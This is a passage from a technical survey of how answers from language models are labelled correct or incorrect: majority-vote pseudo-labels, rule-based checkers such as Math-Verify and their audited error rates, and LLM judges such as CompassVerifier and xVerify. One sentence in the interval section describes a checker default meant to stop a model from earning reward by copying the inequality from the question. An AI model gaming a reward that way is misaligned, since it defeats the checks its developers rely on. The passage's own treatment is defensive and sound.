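Albalak and colleagues acknowledge both flaws in their version. They sampled 64 solutions per problem from a small Llama model and five to eight from a much larger one, and kept a problem if any solution matched the reference answer. If the small model produces a wrong reference answer 5% of the time, the problem has a 96% chance of being kept after 64 attempts.

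*rStar2-Agent* required at least two of 16 attempts to match the reference answer for its forum questions. This lowers the chance of keeping a wrong reference that the solver matches 5% of the time to 19%, but it equally lowers the chance of keeping a correct reference that the solver matches just as rarely. Agreement on a different answer is a better warning sign. If 2 of 16 attempts match the reference and 13 agree on something else, a person should check the question.

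The wrong references that survive are the most likely to earn rewards in training, because a model has already produced them. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls wrong references made from the model's own wrong answers "active" and treats them separately from "inactive" ones.

### Letting the pool vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used no stored reference answers. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on test questions without giving it the answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, the most common final answer becomes the reference, and each response that matches it earns a reward of 1. At the start of training with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of these majority answers were right, but 92% of the resulting response labels were correct.

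Both figures can be true because a wrong response is correctly labelled as wrong whenever it differs from the reference, even if the reference is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

| | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Responses sharing one wrong answer | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Responses with wrong answers that occur only once | 11 | 14 | 13 |
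| Majority answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Correct labels | 16 | 14 | 13 |

The majority answer is right for only one question in three, but 43 of the 48 labels (90%) are right. When the majority answer is wrong, the responses that gave it are wrongly labelled correct, and any correct responses are wrongly labelled incorrect. Both groups are small if the wrong answers are scattered. In Zuo and colleagues' experiment, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the untrained model's predictions.

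The 92% is only about five percentage points better than labelling every response incorrect, which would have been right about 87% of the time because the untrained model got about 13% of its AIME answers right. In the three-question example, this method would produce 42 correct labels out of 48, almost as many as the vote.

The positive labels are much less accurate than the labels overall, and only 5 of the 9 in the example belong to correct responses. A reward model that learns by comparing pairs would do badly on them. The three pools yield 111 pairs of a response labelled correct and one labelled incorrect, and in 56 of these the response labelled correct is wrong. Such errors do less harm in Zuo and colleagues' set-up because their method repeats the vote as the model improves, so the references can improve too. The model's AIME score rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. A reward model trained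 once on a stored pool doesn't get improved references.

Labels are less accurate when wrong answers are less scattered. *TR-ICRL* (2026) reports another test on AIME 2024 in which 16.6% of majority answers and 71.7% of rewards were correct. On average, about a third of the responses to questions with a wrong majority answer must therefore have received the wrong reward.

The method fails when most responses share one mistake. If 12 of 16 responses give the same wrong answer, 3 are correct and 1 gives another wrong answer, only that last response gets the right label. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) calls it false consensus when at least three quarters of the responses agree on a wrong answer. Keeping only pools with strong agreement doesn't always help. As agreement increased, the accuracy of majority answers rose from 60% to 89% for a model trained with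 one training method, but fell from 53% to 43% for a model trained with another.

When the majority answer to a true/false question is wrong, every label is reversed, because all the wrong responses agree. There are therefore no lucky hits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use this two-answer case to distinguish bad luck in sampling from a model that favours the wrong answer. If a model is right 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 32% of the time with 5 responses and about 2% with 101. If it is right 40% of the time, those figures are 68% and about 98%. More samples make the majority answer more stable whether or not it is right, and it is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether the model favours the right answer or the wrong one.

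Voting is also least reliable on the questions that a model could learn most from. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), the majority answer was right only 69% of the time on problems where the model's attempts disagreed. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models with 16 responses per question. In 43% of the cases where the majority was wrong, at least one response was correct, and a majority-vote reference would have labelled all such responses 0. Zuo and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500. Its accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and by 17 on the hardest.

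## Extracting and comparing final answers by program

A rule-based checker finds the final answer in a response, cleans up its text and compares it with the reference answer. Suppose a question asks for the midpoint between (5, 3) and (−3, 6). The response ends with `$\boxed{(1.0, 4.5)}$`, and the reference answer is `\left(1,\frac{9}{2}\right)`. Both use LaTeX, a markup language for formulas in which `\boxed` draws a box and `\frac{9}{2}` prints the fraction 9/2.

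The parser looks for a box and copies its contents, (1.0, 4.5). It then removes spaces and commands that affect only appearance, such as `\left` and `\right`, which set the size of the parentheses. The two texts still differ, so the checker converts each into a pair of numbers and compares them one position at a time. Since 1.0 equals 1 and 4.5 equals 9/2, the checker labels the response 1.

Zhang, Li and Fan (2024), in *MARIO Eval*, found that two checkers in common use at the time rejected this response. They also compared checkers with human markers on answers to 5,000 competition problems from the MATH test set. Their own checker agreed with the human markers on 97% of the answers, and three older checkers agreed on 86% to 93%.

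### Finding the answer

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* is a widely used free checker. It searches a response using a list of text patterns, ordered from the most specific answer format to the vaguest. If a pattern matches in several places, the program tries the last match first and works backwards until it finds one it can convert into a mathematical object. Checkers of this kind typically look for a boxed expression first, then a phrase such as "the answer is", then the last number in the text.

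Each pattern can fail in a different way. *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation for a checker from the Hong Kong research group HKUST NLP, includes a problem that uses a box as the symbol for a number's count of divisors. The response contains `\boxed{12}=6` and ends by stating in words that the answer is 6. A parser that always took the contents of the last box would extract 12, but this checker extracts 6. The last-number rule fails on a response such as "That makes 12 apples. I checked this in 2 ways", where it extracts 2.

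The training toolkit XTuner has two parsing modes for grade-school problems. Strict mode accepts only a number after four hash marks, so it misses correct answers in other formats. Flexible mode takes the last number it finds, which sometimes isn't the response's final answer. Math-Verify can make a similar error because, when it can't convert a match, it moves on to the next one, which may be an intermediate result.

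A strict answer format can lower a model's score by more than half. Hugging Face's public leaderboard used to require the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." One response ended by giving a triangle's perimeter as 14 + 7√2 inches, but the old parser didn't find the answer. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that when the company switched checkers and re-evaluated all 3,751 models, they gained an average of 61 of the 1,324 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled because they usually boxed their answers, which the old parser couldn't read.

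A higher score doesn't prove that all the new labels are correct, since a checker that accepts more answers may also accept more wrong ones. But the examples Hugging Face gives are clear errors by the old checker. The effect is also consistent with a finding, cited by Gupta and Joshi, that the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

### When the parser finds nothing

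A 0 for "no answer found" and a 0 for "wrong answer" call for different repairs. Powers, Seum and Slhoub (2026), in *More Accurate or More Efficient?*, kept four outcomes apart when they tested three small models on 1,902 mathematics questions:

- correct, when the extracted answer matched the reference
- wrong answer, when the parser extracted an answer that didn't match
- extraction failure, when the model wrote something but the parser found no usable answer
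- hard failure, when the model crashed, timed out or returned nothing

There were no hard failures and only one extraction failure. Yet Microsoft's Phi-3 got 2.5% of the eighth-grade questions right, compared with 28.9% of the calculus questions. Powers and colleagues attribute the low score to wrong answers, not unreadable ones, but they warn that their prompt may not have suited the model and that they hadn't read its responses to check.

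Their parser is also designed so that extraction rarely fails. If it doesn't find the marker that the prompt asked for, it looks for boxed answers, numbers, symbolic expressions and concluding phrases. Nearly every mathematical response contains a number, so the parser nearly always returns something. If it picks the wrong number from a correct response, the response counts as wrong. A developer can catch these errors by recording which pattern produced each answer and checking a sample of the answers that came from last-resort patterns.

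### Using a language model only to extract

Some responses have no fixed format to search for. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, tested models as travel assistants, a role in which putting the answer in a box would be unnatural. One model answered that the last suitable train "departs at 7:59pm and arrives at 9:27pm". The question was about the departure time, but a rule that takes the last number would extract 27.

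They gave this job to a language model, Qwen3 30B, with a separate prompt for each kind of answer, such as a price, a time or an ordered list of places. The model only extracted the value, and a program then compared it with the reference. This gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake than asking it whether the response is correct. FlagEvalMM, a toolkit for testing models, uses a similar prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the extracting model is told to return the letter of the chosen option even if the response gives only its content.

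People checked 5,760 of the values that Qwen3 extracted. Its accuracy ranged from 95% to 99% across the eight tasks, and from 93% to 99% across the eight models that produced the responses. Two people checked the same 160 values, and their agreement on whether each extraction was right had a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement, so the 0.94 supports the human check but doesn't measure Qwen3's accuracy.

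The effect of an extraction error on a label depends on the task. If the model extracts the wrong price from a correct response, the label is almost certain to change to 0. An error on an incorrect response is unlikely to change the label to 1, because the extracted price would have to match the reference price by chance. On a yes/no question, extracting the opposite answer always reverses the label.

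Kartáč and colleagues corrected for these errors with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses a hand-checked sample to remove bias from an average. It suits evaluation, where the goal is an accurate average score. It can't identify which individual labels are wrong, so it wouldn't clean up a training set.

### Cleaning up the text

After extracting an answer, Math-Verify removes formatting commands, boxes, stray spaces and units. It repairs common LaTeX mistakes, such as `\frac13` for one third, and reduces "x = 1" to 1. It then converts the result into an object in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. At this stage, an old checker on the leaderboard could parse a simple fraction but failed on many intervals, matrices and percentages.

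Cleaning an answer can remove information needed to compare it correctly. HKUST NLP's checker drops the degree sign from a standalone angle, so 45° becomes 45 and doesn't match the same angle in radians, π/4, which is about 0.785. The checker does convert the angle in sin 20° to radians, so the sine comes out right.

Percentages are also hard to compare. Math-Verify converts 10% to 0.1, which helps if the reference is 0.1. If the question asks "what percentage?" and the reference is 10, a checker needs another rule to accept the converted answer. HKUST NLP's checker has a rule for comparing percentages with decimals, and in its published tests it treats 3.04 and 0.0304 as equal. That is correct if 3.04 is a percentage, but if both numbers are lengths in metres, the checker accepts an answer that is wrong by a factor of 100.

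Hugging Face recommends turning off some repairs when the labels will serve as rewards, so that the policy has to write valid LaTeX. This makes sense for a policy, which can learn to fix its formatting, but the same settings are a poor choice for labelling an outcome reward model's training data. A correct answer with a formatting error may be labelled 0, and the reward model then learns to treat such errors as a sign of wrong mathematics.

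### Comparing the two answers

Math-Verify first checks whether the two cleaned texts are identical, which takes the least compute. It then checks whether the two objects have the same structure in SymPy, which is enough to match a + b with b + a. For numbers, it checks whether they agree to a set precision. Finally, it subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero.

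Zhang and colleagues give another pair, from a question about factoring 36 − 4x². The reference is 4(3 − x)(3 + x) and the response is −4(x − 3)(x + 3). The two differ in text and structure, and they can't be compared as single numbers because x has no value. Both products expand to 36 − 4x², so their difference is zero and the response is correct. The two older checkers rejected this response too.

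Symbolic simplification can take a very long time, so checkers set a time limit. HKUST NLP's default is 5 seconds per comparison, while CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier*, a wrapper around Math-Verify, defaults to 30. If a comparison times out, the answers may still be equivalent.

Exact matching settles few cases when the answers are varied. *AutoVerifier* (2026) ran a control test that used only exact matches between cleaned texts, numbers, option letters and fixed verdict words. These rules could decide only 502 of 8,295 examples (about 6%) from four answer-checking benchmarks, and got 96.4% of those right. They decided no examples from two of the benchmarks. Such benchmarks tend to favour difficult cases, so exact matching should do much better on ordinary arithmetic.

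### How close is close enough?

A relative tolerance t accepts a response x for a reference r if

|x − r| ≤ t × |r|.

A checker in *Where the Verifier Fails* uses a relative tolerance of t = 0.0001, so it accepts off-by-one answers when the reference is 10,000 or more. For a reference of 10,000, the permitted error is 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, so 10,001 passes, while for a reference of 9,999 it is 0.9999, so 10,000 fails.

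Overall, it accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers, but the rate depended on the size of the correct answer. It would reject every off-by-one answer in a set with small whole-number answers, but give all of them a label of 1 in a set of counting problems with five-digit answers.

With a tighter relative tolerance, the reference must be larger before an off-by-one answer passes. HKUST NLP's default is one part in a billion, so such an answer passes only when the reference is around a billion or more. But a tolerance this tight rejects 0.333 for 1/3, which is off by one part in a thousand. CAMEL-AI's wrapper rounds to six decimal places by default, so it accepts 0.333333 for 1/3 but rejects 0.3333. No single setting suits both exact counts and rounded measurements, so it is safer to require an exact match when the reference is a count and to allow rounding only when the question does.

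### Different kinds of answer

For multiple-choice questions, Math-Verify can search for a letter from A to D. Hugging Face advises against combining this search with Math-Verify's other searches, because the program takes the first match and often finds a stray letter in the text. In a response that begins "A train leaves at noon" and ends "so the answer is C", the program could extract A.

Checkers usually delete units, so that "10 cm" matches 10. A checker that only deletes them will also match 10 cm with 10 m, and will fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes" because it compares 3 with 180. Keeping the units and converting them would solve both problems, but the checker would then need the unit the question asked for whenever the reference answer omits it.

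One half can be written as `\frac{1}{2}`, `\dfrac{1}{2}` (a larger version of the same fraction), 1/2 or 0.5. Converting answers to symbolic expressions handles these forms easily, while comparing text requires a rule for each. 12/36 equals 1/3, but a teacher who asked for lowest terms might mark it wrong. The reference answer alone doesn't show whether the question asked for lowest terms.

Intervals are harder to compare because the same text can also represent a point or a set. Zhang and colleagues give three questions with the reference answer (−1, 3), which is the centre of a circle in the first, the interval of solutions to |x − 1| < 2 in the second, and the set of roots of x² − 2x − 3 = 0 in the third. The response (3, −1) is correct for the roots but wrong for the centre. Their checker therefore determines the type of answer before comparing answers, although it can't always do this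 from the answer text alone.

Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but by default it rejects 1 < x < 2 when the reference is (1, 2). Hugging Face chose this default because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn a reward by copying the inequality from the question. The rule also rejects inequalities that correctly solve the problem, such as k < −5 when the reference is (−∞, −5). *TinyV* uses this pair as an example of a checker wrongly rejecting a correct response.

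For lists, the checker has to decide whether order matters. Coordinates have an order and the solutions of an equation usually don't, but people write both as numbers separated by commas. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) explains that Math-Verify uses the reference to decide:

| Reference | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | {3, 2, 1} | Rejected, because parentheses in the reference mean that order matters |
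| 1, 2, 3 | {3, 2, 1} | Accepted, because a bare list in the reference counts as a set |
| {3, 2, 1} | {1, 2, 3} | Accepted, because both are sets |

This works if the reference answer follows the same convention. If the reference lists the roots of an equation as (−1, 3), a correct response that gives (3, −1) can be marked wrong, along with every other correct response in the pool that uses that order.

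Math-Verify accepts {1, 2, 3, 4} for {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} because the two sets are equal. It compares matrices entry by entry after checking that they have the same shape. Vectors need some leniency about layout, because the reference answer may be a column containing −7, 16 and 5 while the response has (−7, 16, 5) on one line.

When a question has several answers, a response may put each in its own box. An early version of Math-Verify had trouble with this, but since an update in February 2025 it parses `\boxed{1},\boxed{2}` as the set {1, 2}. A response may also write two solutions as 1 ± √19, which HKUST NLP's checker expands into 1 − √19 and 1 + √19 before comparing. If the reference is "16, 3, 1, 1" and the response is "w = 16, d = 3, a = 1, b = 1", the checker has to remove the variable names while keeping the values in order.

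### An audit with rewritten references

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, a study from September 2026, Esther Xin tested checkers on rewritten reference answers instead of model responses. The rewrites, such as adding a space or a trailing full stop, can't change an answer's meaning, so any rejection must be a false negative and nobody has to judge it. Deliberately changing the meaning, for example by adding 1, tests for false positives in the same way.

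Xin started from 4,990 distinct answers. Of these, 2,990 came from three mathematics datasets and 2,000 were synthetic, because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the real ones. Applying 43 kinds of rewriting and running four checker configurations produced 307,420 verdicts. Xin scored each configuration only on formats that it is meant to handle, so a program that just compares short answers didn't lose marks for failing to open a box. About 114,000 of the verdicts counted towards these results for correct answers:

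| Configuration | Inputs | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up from DeepSeek-Math | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Text, then numbers, then SymPy | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The second configuration never rejected a correct answer that it processed, but it crashed or timed out on one input in eight. It returned no verdict on any of the 634 sets or the 2,062 unreduced fractions. A developer could get verdicts on these by sending them to another checker, but not if crashes were counted as rejections. Counting them that way would also make the checker appear to catch every wrong answer in any format that always crashes it.

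Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures with LaTeX extraction and 74.1% with plain expressions. In one example, neither configuration accepted `\frac{1}{2}` when a full stop or line break followed it. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy text rather than difficult mathematics, and that most of it should be easy to fix.

But the 93.0% partly reflects the choice of tests. Half of the inputs for that configuration (15,704 of 31,266) were whitespace and punctuation rewrites. The configuration rejected 37.2% of these and a similar share of the rewritten sets, 37.5%. Sets account for only 3.8% of the failures because few were tested. On a collection of problems about sets, fixing the punctuation failures would leave most of the failures in place.

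The range from 53.8% to 95.2% also needs care because the configurations weren't all scored on the same inputs, as the table shows. The lowest figure is for Math-Verify restricted to plain expressions, although Hugging Face recommends using both kinds of extraction together on model responses. Without the synthetic answers, the range narrows to 57.5% to 88.3%, and the text clean-up program drops from first place to second, at 87.8%.

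Math-Verify's LaTeX extraction only works on formulas inside markers such as dollar signs or a box. Whole responses usually contain these markers, and a full stop at the end of a sentence normally falls outside them. An isolated answer with a full stop attached is therefore a harder test than most real responses. CAMEL-AI's wrapper can add the markers automatically, so two developers who both use Math-Verify may get different labels for the same text.

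In Xin's audit, the two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the same 31,266 correct answers. Reproducing a set of labels therefore requires knowing the checker's version and extraction settings as well as its name.

### Errors on real responses

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) measures how often checkers fail on answers written by models. It uses 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and 8,000 responses from four models. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 of these judgements, including some from a general science set, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (kappa = 0.93).

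They then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses from the strongest of the four models, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives each checker's recall, or 1 − b. The last column comes from the general science set, which includes physics and finance.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
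| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Average recall over the four mathematics sets was between 0.86 and 0.93, so the false negative rate b was 7% to 14%. In general science, b was 42% to 65%. The verl checker, which mostly compares text, did worst throughout. The other two can interpret LaTeX, which helped a lot on Skywork-OR1, but they still missed about half of the correct answers in science.

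One rejected response gave 45° where the reference was π/4. Another gave n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 where the reference used the standard shorthand for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n. Recall was also lower for stronger models, which Huang and colleagues explain by noting that these models solve harder questions, whose answers tend to be more complicated. A checker that worked well on last year's model may therefore reject a larger share of a stronger model's correct responses.

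Precision was at least 0.99 in mathematics and 0.98 in science, so nearly every accepted response matched the reference. Precision is this high partly because a strong model gives few wrong answers that a checker could accept. If 80% of responses are correct, a checker with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.93 accepts nearly 4% of the incorrect ones. GPT-4o also used the stored references, so these figures don't include errors caused by wrong references.

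The *TinyV* audit looked only at rejected responses. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to sample four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems in a version of Big-Math. They kept the roughly 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed a checker called Prime Verifier. Two language models then judged each one. Both accepted about 87,000 (38.5%), and the researchers counted only these as correct. They read 200 of these and found one mistake.

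Like Zhu and Kang's 16.4%, the 38.5% is a share of rejected responses and not b, but the counts allow a rough estimate of b. There were about a million responses, four to each problem, and if nearly all had boxed answers, the checker accepted about 774,000. If almost all of those were right, there were about 861,000 correct responses in total, and the checker rejected 87,000 of them. That makes b about 10%, within the range that Huang and colleagues found for mathematics. It would be higher if many responses had no box. Gupta and Joshi report a similar b of 10.4%, with no false positives, for a rule-based checker on MATH-500.

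The most common cause of these rejections was ordinary language in the reference or the response, as when the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the response was "odd". Formatting came second and notation third. Some cases are debatable, such as 1.3% for a reference of 1.27%, which the researchers give as an example of a correct answer but a strict examiner might not accept. But the researchers probably missed some correct responses by requiring two models to agree, and they excluded most extraction failures by leaving out responses without a box.

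The false negatives were also concentrated on certain prompts. The 87,000 responses came from about 40,000 prompts, an average of more than two out of a possible four per affected prompt. If a reference contains words that the checker can't handle, the checker is likely to reject every correct response in the pool.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

In Xin's audit, Math-Verify with LaTeX extraction rejected 20.1% of correct answers. On the mathematics responses that Huang and colleagues collected, it rejected between 5% and 12%. The two studies may have used different settings, but the rates could differ this much even with the same settings.

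Suppose that correct answers come in several forms. If w₁ is the share written in the first form and b₁ is the share of those that the checker rejects, and so on for the other forms, the overall false negative rate is

b = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + …

Xin measured the rejection rate for each kind of rewrite, but the test didn't contain those kinds in the proportions that models produce. Huang and colleagues measured the total rejection rate for particular models and questions, with the proportions that occurred naturally. Their method shows how many labels are likely to be wrong in a similar dataset, but it relies on GPT-4o's judgement and doesn't isolate the cause. With Xin's method, each error is certain, and the test can expose a precise fault, such as the jump at 10,000, that a random sample of responses might never reveal.

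Xin describes the audit as giving a lower bound on the errors in real responses, because it covers only formatting and simple equivalence. That would hold only if the rewrites occurred no more often in the test than in practice. For Math-Verify with LaTeX extraction, the rejection rate was 37.2% for whitespace and punctuation rewrites and about 2.8% for everything else. With half of the inputs in each group, the overall rate is 20.1%. If only 10% of a model's correct answers had stray spaces or punctuation, it would be

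0.10 × 37.2% + 0.90 × 2.8% ≈ 6.2%.

If none did, it would be 2.8%, and fixing how the checker handles full stops would greatly improve its audit score without changing any labels.

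## Language models as judges of correctness

Fixed rules miss some matches that a mathematician would find obvious. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) describe a reference answer that is an infinite product with the index n, and a response that gave the same product with the index m. The letter doesn't affect the value, but SymPy, the algebra library behind Math-Verify, failed to match the two. The team therefore used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a judge. They gave it the problem, the reference answer and the answer from the response, and it returned "Equivalent" or "Not Equivalent".

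### What a judge receives

For a prompt x and a response y, the label from a judge is

ℓ(x, y) = 1 if J(x, h(y), r(x)) is "correct", and 0 otherwise,

where J is the judge, r(x) is the reference answer and h(y) is whatever part of the response the developer passes on.

A rule-based checker usually compares only the two answers. A judge that also has the question can settle cases that the answers alone leave open. If a question asks how much a price changed when it fell by 5, the reference might be −5 and the response 5, and both can be right. The question's wording also shows whether a fraction must be in lowest terms and, if the reference lists several possible answers, whether one is enough. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 30 such patterns from the reasons human annotators wrote down for their decisions.

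The developer also has to choose whether to give the judge the whole response or only its final answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, tested judges both ways and found them very sensitive to the choice. The responses in their test averaged 4,553 tokens, so a judge that gets only the contents of the final box has far less to read. But the answer may be extracted wrongly before the judge sees it. Under the guidelines of Liu and colleagues, a response that answers every part of a question at different points in its reasoning is correct, even if it never gathers the answers together. A judge that receives only the last box would reject it.

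The rules for treating two answers as equivalent vary by subject. Li and colleagues' annotators accepted both "NaCl" and "sodium chloride", and both common and Latin names in biology. In physics, they checked units and conversions.

Some judges have to check the solution without a reference answer, which is much harder. The rest of this section covers only judges that receive one.

### A judge prompt, part by part

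Liu and colleagues published the prompt that they used for general models. In paraphrase, it has these instructions:

| Instruction to the judge | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Treat the reference as correct and the question as valid, and don't solve the problem again | The judge replacing the reference with its own answer, which may be wrong |
| Compare final answers only and ignore errors in the reasoning | Rejecting a right answer because of a slip along the way |
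| Accept different expressions that mean the same thing | Rejecting √8 when the reference is 2√2 |
| If a question has several parts or blanks, require all of them | Accepting a response that gets one blank right out of three |
| Ignore the box around an answer | Treating formatting as part of the answer |
| Label refusals and unfinished, repetitive or irrelevant responses "invalid" | Confusing these with complete but wrong answers |
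| Return only the verdict | Explanations that a program can't convert into a label |

The question, the reference answer and the response follow, each between its own start and end markers. The markers help the judge distinguish the text it has to assess from its instructions.

Three examples from the benchmark illustrate the verdicts. A response of √8 to a problem with the reference answer 2√2 is correct. A response that sorted 17 words alphabetically but put "octennial" before "ocean" is incorrect, because the answer depends on the order. A response about a droplet of molten lead that stopped in the middle of a word is invalid.

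The first instruction lets wrong references cause wrong labels, as they do with a rule-based checker. It also conflicts with how Liu and colleagues labelled their test. Their annotators used "invalid" for broken questions and incomplete references as well as for unusable responses, but a judge that follows the prompt can't mark a question or a reference as faulty.

The prompt's output instructions also conflict. It asks for a single letter (A, B or C), then a few lines later asks for one of the words "correct", "incorrect" or "invalid". A program that accepted only letters would lose the verdicts of any judge that followed the second instruction.

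Longer prompts from the same project have the judge analyse the answers before deciding. Two of them tell it to work out what the question requires, including whether a response must match the whole reference or only one of its alternatives. Another allows numerical differences of up to 1%, which is too loose for counting problems.

### Verdicts other than yes and no

General models use the "invalid" verdict poorly. GPT-4o's average accuracy was 76.4% when Liu and colleagues counted invalid responses as incorrect, but fell to 67.7% when it had to distinguish invalid responses from incorrect ones. The accuracy of their own largest judge fell only from 90.8% to 89.4%. They found that general models often overlooked repetition and truncation, though the conflict in the prompt may also have lowered these models' scores.

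The "invalid" label describes the response, and the prompt has no "unclear" option for reporting the judge's own uncertainty, so a judge that can't decide has to guess. Aggarwal and colleagues did give their human annotators an "I don't know" option. A developer can get a similar result from a model by asking for several verdicts under different prompts and setting aside the responses on which the verdicts differ. This removes doubtful labels, but also many of the responses with unusual or complicated answers.

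### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a general model prompted to give an immediate verdict. It needs no training, and the developer can change its rules by editing the prompt. However, the model can't write out any reasoning before it answers. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) describes a judge called Seed-Verifier that compared answers using human-written principles and returned YES or NO. Its verdict on 2¹⁹ and 524288, which are equal, was sometimes YES and sometimes NO.

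Other judges reason before giving a verdict. ByteDance trained Seed-Thinking-Verifier to write out its comparison first, and treated each verdict in training as the answer to a problem with a known solution. The resulting verdicts were more consistent but took much more computing time. *SCI-Verifier* applies the same idea to scientific answers.

Reasoning doesn't always make a judge more accurate. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.0% on one set of responses but lowered it from 96.2% to 95.9% on another. Reasoning also nearly doubled the number of tokens.

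Judges that reason can still give inconsistent verdicts. Aggarwal and colleagues used the open reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B to compare eight answers to each question, two at a time. It sometimes matched one answer with a second and the second with a third, but not the first with the third, even though equality is transitive. The team wrote a procedure to resolve these contradictions and kept a question only if at least five of the eight answers ended up in one group.

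A verifier fine-tuned only to judge correctness can be small and reliably returns its verdict in a fixed form, but it may work only with the prompt it was trained on. When Liu and colleagues gave two such verifiers a prompt from another benchmark, neither followed the instructions, and the researchers recorded no scores for either.

A developer's settings can also prevent a judge from returning a verdict. In one experiment, Li and colleagues limited each judge's output to eight tokens. The reasoning models and two of the trained verifiers returned no valid verdicts, so their scores of zero don't measure how well they compare answers.

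The remaining kind is a classifier, which returns a score instead of words. A developer can build one by replacing a model's text output with a single number. Another way is to take the probabilities that a judge gives to YES and NO as its next word and calculate

s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

A classifier of this kind resembles an outcome reward model, except that it also receives the reference answer. The developer has to choose a threshold to turn its score into a label. If two correct responses score 0.95 and 0.60 and an incorrect one scores 0.70, no threshold labels all three correctly. A threshold of 0.5 accepts all of them, while 0.8 rejects both the incorrect response and the correct one that scored 0.60. The score makes it easy to set aside doubtful cases, such as those between 0.3 and 0.8. Chen and colleagues warn against applying thresholds to judges trained to grade the general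 quality of a response, because that training doesn't teach them to make a yes-or-no decision about correctness.

### How xVerify got its labels

A verifier must itself be trained on responses labelled for correctness. Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses from 19 models to questions in 24 datasets. The questions covered multiple choice, mathematics, short answers and classification, such as naming the topic of a text. The researchers varied whether the prompt included worked examples, asked for reasoning and prescribed an answer format, which gave eight combinations. They chose 36,941 of these responses for training.

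GPT-4o labelled every response twice, with a different prompt each time. People checked the training responses that received two different labels, and also the harder mathematics. All other responses kept the label that GPT-4o gave both times.

Two matching verdicts from the same model are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model may make the same errors under both prompts. Suppose GPT-4o is wrong 4% of the time under each prompt. Both verdicts would be wrong only 0.16% of the time if the errors were independent, but 4% of the time if they were the same, and xVerify would learn those errors. Agreement alone isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. The test scores are more trustworthy than the training labels, because people checked every response in the test sets.

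Chen and colleagues then created more examples by changing the form of existing ones. They renumbered multiple-choice options, added irrelevant options, and rewrote closing sentences such as "The answer is B" using more than 1,000 patterns. For mathematics, they produced three to five equivalent versions of each reference answer, mostly with GPT-4o. This enlarged the training set to 43,204 examples, which they used to fine-tune 14 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

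On 6,468 responses from datasets that Chen and colleagues had kept out of training, a 3-billion-parameter xVerify model was right 96.23% of the time and GPT-4o 96.18%, a difference of about three responses. It is fairer to call the xVerify model about as good as GPT-4o and much smaller than to call it better, as Chen and colleagues do.

### How CompassVerifier got its labels

Liu and colleagues began with more than 1.3 million responses from 53 models and sorted them by how hard they were to judge. Three sizes of the general model Qwen2.5 gave immediate verdicts, and Math-Verify also voted on some mathematics datasets. If all the verdicts agreed, the team discarded the response as too easy to be useful.

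DeepSeek-V3, a larger general model, then judged the remaining responses under several prompts, this time with reasoning. Responses on which its verdicts agreed became training data, 54,420 in total. People labelled about 5,000 of the responses still in dispute, and most of the valuable ones went into the test set.

The basic training labels are therefore verdicts that DeepSeek-V3 gave consistently, and they have the same weakness as GPT-4o's matching verdicts. Specialists checked 5,000 labelled examples for errors and recorded why the judges had failed. The team grouped these reasons into more than 20 kinds of error and used DeepSeek-V3 to generate 24,294 new examples based on them.

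A further 18,118 examples trained the judge to recognise the same formula in different forms. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote each reference in one to three ways, an algebra program checked that the versions were equivalent, and specialists read a sample. Because the program had to confirm each equivalence, the examples probably include few that rule-based checkers miss.

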